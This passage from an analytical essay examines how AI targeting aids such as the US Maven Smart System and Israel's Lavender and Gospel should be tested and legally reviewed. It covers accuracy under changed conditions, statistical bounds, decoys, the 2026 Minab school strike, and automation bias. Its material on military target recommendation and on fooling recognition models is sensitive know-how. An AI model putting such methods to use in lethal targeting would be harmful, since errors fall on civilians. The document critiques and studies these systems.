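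But the eight elements apply to each function separately, so a busy office could complete every line without ever having soldiers fire the finished sight at a mix of drones and decoys. The simplest remedy is a final trial of the whole sight, with its own pass mark. Testers would count all wrong shots and stray bullets, then use the results for each function to find the cause. This trial needs soldiers, live ammunition, a safe range and a lot of flying in bad weather, so it will be the most expensive item in the matrix and the first that a hurried programme office wants to drop.

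## Maven and target recognition when conditions change

Trials in bad weather are worthwhile because a recognition model that does well on a clear day can fail in snow. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the main target-recommendation software of the US armed forces. Its published trial results are now old, but the United States relied on the system in its 2026 war against Iran. During that war, a strike on a primary school killed more than a hundred children, and Maven's part in the strike is still in dispute.

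### What Maven takes in and what its users see

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to process drone video with machine learning. It has since grown into a platform, built by the software company Palantir, that combines many kinds of information on one map. Katrina Manson, who covers defence technology for Bloomberg, reported in February 2024 that its inputs included satellite pictures, infrared and radar images, and locations from intercepted communications. By May 2026 it received more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026).

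Each learned detector searches images for the kinds of object in its training data, such as tanks or ships, and draws a box around anything that scores above the decision threshold. The platform puts the result on the map alongside information about the same place from other sources and older intelligence records. In the version Manson described in 2024, yellow boxes marked possible targets, and blue boxes marked friendly forces or places that troops must not strike. A user can examine a possible target and send it to the people who choose a weapon and approve an attack.

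A building can therefore reach the list without any detector having processed an image of it. Intelligence staff may have recorded it as a barracks years ago, and the platform can show that record alongside a tank that a detector found this morning. An accuracy trial of the detectors would cover only the tank.

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models. With these models, including Anthropic's Claude, the figure rose to 5,000, GZERO Media reports. That is about one every 17 seconds around the clock, so the time anyone can spend on each target depends on how many people share the work. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding".

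Because Maven is not part of a weapon, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy probably does not require anyone to test it. Very few figures on how often Maven is wrong are public, so a lawyer who wanted them would have to ask.

### Snow and a new viewing angle

Manson's 2024 article contained the most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

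"Identified correctly" might mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks. A reviewer would need to know which, and would also want the soldiers' score in snow, since people also have trouble spotting white vehicles on white ground.

An earlier Air Force experiment failed in a more worrying way, according to a December 2021 Defense One report by Patrick Tucker on a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson. Engineers trained a target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

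The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the errors. It still shows why a minimum confidence score is a poor safeguard. If a lawyer had approved the program on condition that nobody act on a score below 0.8, most of the wrong answers would probably have met that condition.

Both results are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. No newer accuracy figures for Maven seem to be public. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven's image analysis, announced a pilot scheme to accredit its image models, but it does not appear to have published results. GZERO Media's summary of Manson's interview, *How AI is transforming warfare and the US military with Katrina Manson* (2026), still describes algorithms failing "when the battlefield changes", but does not say how often.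 Measurements of how much accuracy falls have to come from academic work on public data.

### Controlled experiments

Much of the radar research uses MSTAR, a collection of images of military vehicles that the US government made in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture and works at night and through cloud. Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on MSTAR images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees. It correctly identified ten types of vehicle seen at 15 degrees 99.1 per cent of the time. In another test, with four types seen at 30 degrees, accuracy was still 96.1 per cent.

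A change of viewing angle evidently does not always ruin performance. But results on MSTAR overstate how well the models recognize vehicles, for much the same reason as in the earlier example of tanks on churned mud. The collectors photographed different vehicles on different patches of ground, so a model can identify a vehicle partly from its surroundings. Weijie Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a result among the things that contributed to it. The networks used the radar clutter around the vehicle as well as the vehicle itself, to a degree that varied with the network's design.

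Accuracy fell more in a satellite-image task that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included in WILDS, a set of tests for distribution shift. The model had to assign each building or piece of land to one of 62 categories, including "military facility" and "educational institution". They trained it on images from before 2013. It was right about 60 per cent of the time on other images from those years, and about 53 per cent overall on images from 2016 onwards. For Africa, accuracy on the later images was only about 32 per cent.

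Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. *REOBench* (2025), by Xiang Li and colleagues, tested existing models pretrained on large collections of satellite and aerial images. The models performed six tasks, including finding objects and classifying scenes, on images altered in twelve ways, such as adding haze, blurring the picture or rotating it. Performance fell by anywhere from under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, depending on the task, model and alteration. Software produced the haze, so real haze could be easier or harder for the models. But each altered image shows exactly the same scene as the original, so the experiment isolates the cause of the drop, which the Air Force's experiment could not do.

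The performance drops in these studies range from trivial to severe, and how large a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much performance will drop. A reviewer cannot infer that a model that performs well from a new angle will also perform well in a new season, so someone has to measure both.

### How much a clean test supports

A system that makes no errors in testing can still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*. For large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 error-free trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 per cent.

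| Independent trials | Errors seen | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Three hundred frames from a drone video of one truck are not independent, because they are nearly the same picture. If a test set has 300 pictures but only ten different vehicles, and the model always succeeds or fails on a whole vehicle, the testers have run only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent. A lawyer reading a test report should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the images cover.

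The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. If 285 of the 300 trials were in clear weather and 15 in snow, a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent for clear weather but about 18 per cent for snow.

The same mixture can make an average misleading. A hypothetical model might be right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow. If a share *w* of the pictures is clear and the rest are snowy, its overall accuracy is 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*). On a test set with 95 clear pictures for every 5 snowy ones, that gives 87 per cent. If the army then fights through a winter in which only 40 per cent of pictures are clear, the same model's accuracy is 54 per cent. To redo the sum for any campaign, a reviewer needs the separate figures for clear weather and snow, not just the 87 per cent average.

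### Testing by condition and setting limits

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each condition, as in the matrix that Sanders and Copeland proposed for legal reviews. Public data for such testing are improving. In 2025, Yongxiang Liu and colleagues released *ATRNet-STAR*, a collection of more than 190,000 radar images covering 40 types of vehicle, about ten times the size of MSTAR. It includes separate tests for changes of scene, viewing angle and radar band.

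The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly, though. Four kinds of weather, three viewing angles, two sensors, five types of terrain, and vehicles with and without camouflage make 240 combinations. At 300 independent trials per combination, testers would need 72,000 trials. No programme office will pay for that many with real vehicles, so testers have to choose combinations that seem likely or dangerous. A lawyer can conclude from such a test that the model meets a stated standard in the combinations tested. For the rest, the lawyer depends on an engineer's argument that they are similar enough to the tested ones, and the file should contain that argument.

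Measured results can then become declared operating limits, such as a rule that analysts must not rely on Maven's tank labels when snow covers the ground. This gives the lawyer specific limits to approve, provided that somebody can tell when the system is outside them. Analysts can see snow, and software can block labels when the camera's angle is outside the permitted range. But if an enemy has repainted its vehicles since the last training run, the analyst and the software might not notice until the system starts making mistakes.

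Engineers try to cover such cases with a second program that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. A simple version raises the alarm when the model's highest confidence score is low. The Air Force experiment shows the weakness of this method, and Hein and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason for it. They proved that a common kind of neural network gives high confidence scores to almost any input far enough from its training data. Better alarms use the model's internal representations to measure how far a picture is from the training pictures.

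Such an alarm can help a lot. In the invented example, suppose it catches 90 per cent of snowy pictures and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of clear ones. In the winter campaign, out of every 100 pictures, the system would keep 38 clear ones and 6 snowy ones. It would be right on about 36 of those 44, or 82 per cent, compared with 54 per cent without the alarm. But people would have to check the other 56 pictures themselves. They may not have time, and an army that bought the system for its speed would be tempted to switch the alarm off.

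The 90 per cent figure is itself a test result, and it holds for the kinds of unfamiliar picture the testers used. A lawyer can count a good alarm as one of the feasible precautions the law requires, and can set a condition that nobody disables it. However, the fact that the alarm has not gone off is not evidence that a particular label is right.

### Simulation and decoys

Simulation can generate images of snow at any time, and of thousands of vehicles without anyone having to drive them. Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained models only on computer-generated radar images of vehicles and tested them only on real ones, using an Air Force collection that pairs the two. Models trained in the ordinary way did poorly on the real images. After the researchers varied the training images, changed the loss function and combined several models, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent.

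That recovery is impressive, but they needed the real images to confirm it. Failure in simulation is a good reason to run a real trial or restrict the system, but success is weaker evidence because the simulator's designers may have left out whatever causes the model to fail. The evidence is weaker still if the supplier trained the model on the same simulator.

Adversarial trials test a system under conditions that an enemy creates on purpose. Paul Scharre describes one in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect people, using Marines who walked around it. They then asked eight Marines to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The model had learned only what walking people looked like,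 so it missed the Marines under the moving box, which a sentry would probably have noticed.

Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses of war, so they are part of the normal or expected use for which a lawyer reviews a targeting aid. If testers find a simple trick that makes the model label buses as missile launchers, the lawyer can conclude that an enemy may cause the same error in war and that the system needs a safeguard. If all their tricks fail, the lawyer learns only that these testers could not fool this version in the time they had. The test is more informative if the testers are independent and get a bonus for fooling the model.

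### Reasoning beyond the tests

All these methods leave gaps between the tested conditions. Engineers can use physics to predict how a fuse will behave in such gaps, but they cannot do this for a recognition model. An engineer with access can read all of the model's parameters and still not know which features of a picture it will rely on next winter. This is what people usually mean when they call such models opaque.

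Explanation tools are of limited help. Some are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several of these by scrambling a trained model's parameters, which destroys what it has learned, and some tools still produced much the same highlights. An explanation can still reveal a fault, as the Shapley values did with the radar clutter. A lawyer who learns that a model recognises tanks by the ground beneath them has good grounds to refuse approval, but seeing the turret highlighted is a much weaker reason to approve the model.

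Opacity also makes it hard to carry results over from one model to another. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random starting values. The models got almost identical scores on ordinary held-out data but differed noticeably under changed conditions. If a supplier calls a new version "equivalent" because its test score is unchanged, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it will perform as the old one did when conditions change.

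A model's opacity needn't prevent its approval, but the approval should stay close to what the testers measured. Soldiers are opaque too, and armies trust gunners on the strength of training and exams, which is a fair argument against demanding a full explanation of how a model works. But armies have centuries of experience of how people go wrong when they are tired, frightened or looking through fog, and a new gunner tends to go wrong in the same ways as the last one, whereas nobody has that experience with a model that is three months old.

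### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven faced a very large test when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April (Vision of Humanity, 2026).

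At that scale, even a low error rate produces many errors. If a reviewer had 300 error-free trials supporting an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate, there could still be ten wrong targets on the first day and 130 by 9 April. The true number might be far smaller, but the reviewer could not rule out those figures from the trials.

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

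### What the evidence on Minab establishes

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security notes that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, that video from the same day shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door, and that only the United States is known to operate Tomahawks in this war. A preliminary American assessment, described to CBS News, found the United States "likely" responsible. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

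The American government has not accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but later told reporters, "I don't think it was us," according to an Associated Press story in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

There is also good evidence that American records still listed the school as a military site. The school is less than 100 yards from a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was once inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite pictures and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to the Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. Several news organisations, relying on different officials, have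 reported that the military's target database was out of date. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so this account is well supported but not an official finding.

Old imagery alone cannot explain the mistake, because people had noticed the facts that should have protected the school, but the official target database did not contain them. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some years after the wall went up. That same year an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that a playground and sports markings were visible from above years before the attack.

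The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. Press accounts differ on which crime the mission named. *UN Report* (2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes a finding on "launching an indiscriminate attack", whereas EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes one on making a civilian object the object of an attack. Antiwar.com also says the mission found that the school had been targeted intentionally. That would rule out a stray missile, but planners could still have aimed at the building because they wrongly believed it was military.

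### What remains alleged about Maven's part

In March officials played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They blamed a common human failing in wartime. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign similarly blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and build target lists before a war.

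Bloomberg's September report, as summarised by EconoTimes, had a different emphasis. It drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who said that the records labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. By their account, some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

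These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people could have left the record wrong and Maven could then have passed it on quickly to others who trusted it. The evidence for the stale record is much stronger. The claims about Maven's recommendation and the misplaced trust rest on anonymous sources, although those sources were apparently close to the inquiry. No public evidence shows that an image detector mistook the school for a barracks. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

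It is harder to say whether a slower process would have saved the school. Staff had reviewed the entry several times in peacetime, with ample time, and left it unchanged. But a specialist in civilian harm would have been looking specifically for a school, and a few minutes on the school's website would have been enough to identify it. Speed probably removed some chances to catch a mistake that people had made years earlier.

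Retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, and it matters for responsibility, but the person may have had no information independent of the record. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

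For a legal reviewer, Minab is a different kind of failure from the one in snow, because a flawless tank detector would not have prevented it. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have gone off either, since a false record of a barracks looks just like a true one. A review would have found the weakness only if it treated the database as part of the system. In an exercise, testers could plant out-of-date entries among real ones, provide recent pictures that contradict the planted entries, and count how many of those entries reach the approved list. They could run the exercise at the speed of peacetime planning and again at 1,000 targets a day.

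### The changes since the strike and the unpublished report

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used by the military or civilians. The military has also added more public information, of the kind that might have revealed the school's website, and strengthened the checks on planned targets before a strike.

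These repairs are sensible, but they give Maven a new function with its own error rates. Distinguishing military buildings from schools in satellite images resembles the WILDS task in which accuracy for Africa fell to about 32 per cent. The Pentagon presumably has better images and models, but it has published no figures. If the new check misses a school, the lack of a warning may reassure an analyst who would otherwise have looked more carefully. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a warning helps only if a person acts on it.

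The investigation might settle some of this. In March, Cooper ordered a formal inquiry of a type that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, Reuters reported in Al-Monitor (2026), so it is better suited to establishing who did what than to measuring how often the software is wrong. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held on to it since, Egypt Independent reports. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). By early December, the Pentagon did not seem to have released the findings.

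## Israel's target-recommendation software

The two best-known target-recommendation systems the Israeli military has used in Gaza are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other fixed objects to attack, and Lavender, which, according to some Israeli officers, rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Neither is attached to a weapon, so it is uncertain, as with Maven, whether a legal weapons review has to cover them. The dispute about Lavender is largely about who checked its output and how carefully, and measuring the software's accuracy would not settle that.

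### What each system recommends

The Gospel combines many separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. According to the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), staff first used it in an operation in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on press reports, lists tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants among the objects the system identifies. The list also includes "power targets", civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks so that shocked residents will pressure Hamas.

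Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. The reporters spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets in the war that began in October 2023. According to the officers, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same characteristics in other people. Officers set the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

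No full list of these characteristics is public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender uses these signals.

Besides anonymous officers' accounts, the evidence includes a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool described in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where engineers have examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of anything else. Here they had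 a list of suspected militants and a much larger population that nobody had classified. The lack of a group confirmed to be civilians makes training harder, and it also means testers cannot directly measure how often the model wrongly flags a civilian.

### The sample check and the 20 seconds

The officers told +972 Magazine that the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected, and found its selections about 90 per cent accurate. After that, the officers said, they were to treat the software's choice much like an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

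The main weakness of the check is that the staff looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police. The magazine treats the 10 per cent the staff found incorrect as people outside the military wing, but a person can be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian, so the share who were not lawful targets may have been higher. The staff may also have relied on some of the same records as the software, in which case a false record would have caused the same error in both. The sample size matters less, because if the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the usual margin of error would be three or four percentage points either way.

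A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Other sources said Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer, whom the magazine calls B. He said he spent about that long on each target and checked only that the person was a man, on the assumption that the groups' military wings had no women. A strike still required an examination of the expected civilian harm. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, and adds that Israel routinely runs its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. An 80 per cent score means that four out of five targets are correct only if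 somebody has calibrated the scores.

### The military's account

The military rejects the central claims. In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a fuller statement, published that June and updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF said that Lavender is not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that neither a person's presence in the database nor a suggestion from the Gospel can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

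The statement also sets out three human steps. A trained analyst must independently examine each suggestion and decide whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion. A third person, an operational commander, individually assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm before deciding whether to strike. According to the statement, the tools make errors less likely because analysts see more of the relevant information. The military told The Washington Post, in a comment carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". It does not seem to have published figures that would let anyone test this claim.

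Parts of both accounts could be true. A database that links intelligence sources can feed a model that rates the people in it, and officers under pressure can skip a check that their written procedure requires. The 2023 lecture is harder to reconcile with the denial that any AI tries to predict who is a terrorist, unless the military had stopped using the tool described in the lecture.

The evidence about practice is also limited, because much of it comes from six anonymous officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. Some of the officers described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, so they are less likely to have made it up. Their accounts are better evidence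 of what their own teams did than of how the whole army operated.

### Weapon, means or method of warfare

Lavender and the Gospel injure nobody directly, so the legal argument is about whether they are a "means" or "method" of warfare, the terms Article 36 uses alongside "weapon". Sari and Evans hold the narrow view that software which only informs a commander's decision is neither. This view has the advantage of limiting what states must review, since commanders also rely on weather forecasts, maps and email, and no ministry could review all of them.

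Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco take the broad view in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024). They agree that the Gospel is not a weapon and that commanders may disregard its recommendations. But they define means of warfare to include systems used to "facilitate military operations", such as a surveillance system that can collect information about potential targets. They conclude that the Gospel is a new means of warfare and ought to undergo legal review. Mimran repeated the argument in early 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*.

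In *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, an opinion article in a Dutch military law journal, El Johari reaches the same result by applying the rules on methods of warfare to Lavender. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) also applies Article 36 to decision-support systems. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the status of such systems under humanitarian law ambiguous.

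"Facilitate military operations" is too broad a test because even a fuel lorry would meet it. Buchan's definition of "means" is better because it requires a direct impact on offensive capability. That would exclude a payroll system but probably include a program that picks out people or buildings to attack.

The narrow view also depends on how much people rely on Lavender, which is disputed. If analysts examine every suggestion for themselves, Lavender informs a decision and falls outside Article 36 as Sari and Evans read it. If officers treat its output as an order, people decide very little between its recommendation and the bombing, and even Sari and Evans might count it as a method of warfare. On their reading, a lawyer has to know how much people rely on the software before deciding whether to review it, although a review is one of the main ways to find out.

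This is a good reason for a third view, that states should review such software as a matter of policy, whatever Article 36 requires. Goussac and Liivoja come close to this view with their function-by-function review of any military AI, and Britain already lists software for processing target data among the things its lawyers review. Small legal offices would have more work, but the added burden seems modest given that the software recommends whom to kill.

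### Israel's policy and the missing review

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it says that it reviews its weapons. In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Yaron (2016) described the procedure for the Israeli government at a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. Binding IDF directives require a legal review before a weapon project is formally approved. A lawyer from the Military Advocate General's Corps conducts the review with help from operational, technical and health experts, and considers the weapon's planned uses and normal circumstances of use.

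The review concentrates on three questions:

- Can forces use the weapon discriminately?
- Is it calculated to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
- Does it belong to a category that a treaty binding Israel, or customary law, specifically prohibits or restricts?

A system like Lavender could pass all three even with a very high error rate. It inflicts no wounds, it belongs to no banned category, and forces can use it discriminately if an analyst properly investigates every name. Assaad and Dorsey similarly accept that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle satisfy a formal Article 36 review, and say the problem is how forces use them.

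The Israeli procedure could still be useful because it allows lawyers to approve a weapon subject to restrictions, which must then be included in the operational directives. The rule that analysts may not rely on the Gospel alone is the kind of restriction a review might produce, though the military has not said that it came from one.

No legal weapons review of either system seems to be public. The nearest thing is the military's reply to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), a human rights organisation that asked the military's chief prosecutor in December 2023 to examine the Gospel urgently. ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* reports that the Military Advocate General's Corps replied on 29 February 2024 that the system's use was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law. In an earlier answer under freedom of information law, the military had said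 that a person independently examines the intelligence behind each recommendation and that at least one other party reviews the decision. ACRI was not satisfied, and in April 2024 it asked the Attorney General to set up an independent investigation.

Military lawyers had therefore formed a view on the Gospel by February 2024, more than two years after its first use. ACRI's account of the letter includes no review date, test results or conditions of approval. There is no such letter about Lavender, and El Johari finds "no indication" that the system has undergone an adequate, continuing legal assessment. But Israel does not normally publish its reviews, so the lack of public information is weak evidence that none took place.

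Experts disagree even about Israel's general practice. Mimran, who has served as an operational legal adviser in the Israeli reserves, writes that the United States, unlike Israel, has adopted review procedures without joining the Protocol. Yaron's statement is more direct evidence because it describes binding directives, but it is ten years old and refers throughout to weapons. An official could follow the directives as it describes them without submitting intelligence software for legal review.

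### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose an army uses rating software to screen 10,000 people, of whom 2 per cent, or 200, are lawful targets. All figures in this example are invented and do not describe Lavender. The software finds 90 per cent of the lawful targets, or 180, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800 people, or 490. Only about 27 per cent of the 670 people on the resulting list are lawful targets.

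The supplier could still truthfully call the software about 95 per cent accurate, because it correctly leaves 9,310 people off the list, but software that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate.

| Invented case | Lawful targets flagged | Others flagged | Flagged people who are lawful targets | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 180 of 200 | 490 | 27% | 95% |
| Lower threshold | 192 of 200 | 784 | 20% | 92% |
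| Higher threshold | 120 of 200 | 49 | 71% | 99% |
| Starting threshold, different population | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 | 82% | 94% |

Lowering the threshold adds 306 names to the list, and only 12 of them belong to lawful targets. The added names are much less likely to be lawful targets than the original ones because the software scored them lower. B. told +972 Magazine that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence staff. If so, a sample taken at the earlier setting would not show how many of the added names were wrong.

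The last row shows the same software at the starting threshold, but applied to a group in which one person in five is a lawful target, such as men whom drones have filmed entering a weapons store. The share of correct names triples, although overall accuracy falls slightly. Conversely, an army that tests software on people it already suspects, then applies it to a whole city, will get a much smaller share of correct names than it did in the test.

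Lavender's reported 90 per cent is the share of flagged people who were correctly identified, which is a different measure from the 90 per cent in the example. Four of the magazine's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, though the military denies that any such kill list exists. If the sample result held for all of them, about 3,700 were flagged by mistake. That is one in ten of the people on the list but under 0.2 per cent of the 2.3 million residents, so the same list can seem terrible or excellent depending on which rate is reported.

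Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker had reason to believe about this particular person and whether a feasible check would have revealed a mistake, not on either figure. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. A system's record can support the attacker's belief, but it does not excuse the attacker from opening a file that would have shown that the man with the suspicious phone had bought it second-hand.

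How accurately Lavender identifies militants also has no bearing on whether a strike on them is proportionate. Two of the magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and makes no such judgments by category.

### The check as part of the system

In the invented example, the people checking the list can change the result more than a better model might. Suppose that all the lawful targets are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women. An officer who checks only each person's sex removes 245 names, and 42 per cent of those left are lawful targets. Suppose instead that an analyst reads the file of each person on the same list, rejects nine in ten of the wrongly flagged people and mistakenly rejects one in ten of the lawful targets. That leaves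 211 names, of which 77 per cent are lawful targets.

A review that covered only the software would treat those two arrangements as identical. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) makes the related point that a false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. It warns that if the person passively approves recommendations, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon. The reviewer should therefore find out what information the analyst sees besides the recommendation, how long the analyst has, who can approve a target, and what happens to someone who rejects many recommendations.

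The time needed to investigate targets is easy to estimate in advance. At half an hour each, 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 18 and a half days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. The half hour is an invented figure, and some files would take far longer, but the calculation bears on which precautions are feasible. One of the magazine's sources argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior target. That may be true for a rocket crew about to fire, but it is less convincing for a man asleep at home, because the army could investigate him first and attack a week later.

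### Experiments on deference to automated advice

The military's defence depends on analysts rejecting the software's recommendations when they are wrong. Several experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how far people defer to such advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, identified it from memory, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which the researchers had set at random, and participants could change their answers. They did so in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Because they had only a fading memory to weigh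 against the robot's advice, the result probably exaggerates how far an analyst with a full file would defer, though it is more applicable to an analyst who has only 20 seconds.

Training does not seem to remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a chatbot, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. Part of that gap may reflect the lack of good advice in those three cases, since even a doctor who ignored every bad suggestion would have had less help than the first group. A third group with no chatbot would have separated this effect from that of being misled.

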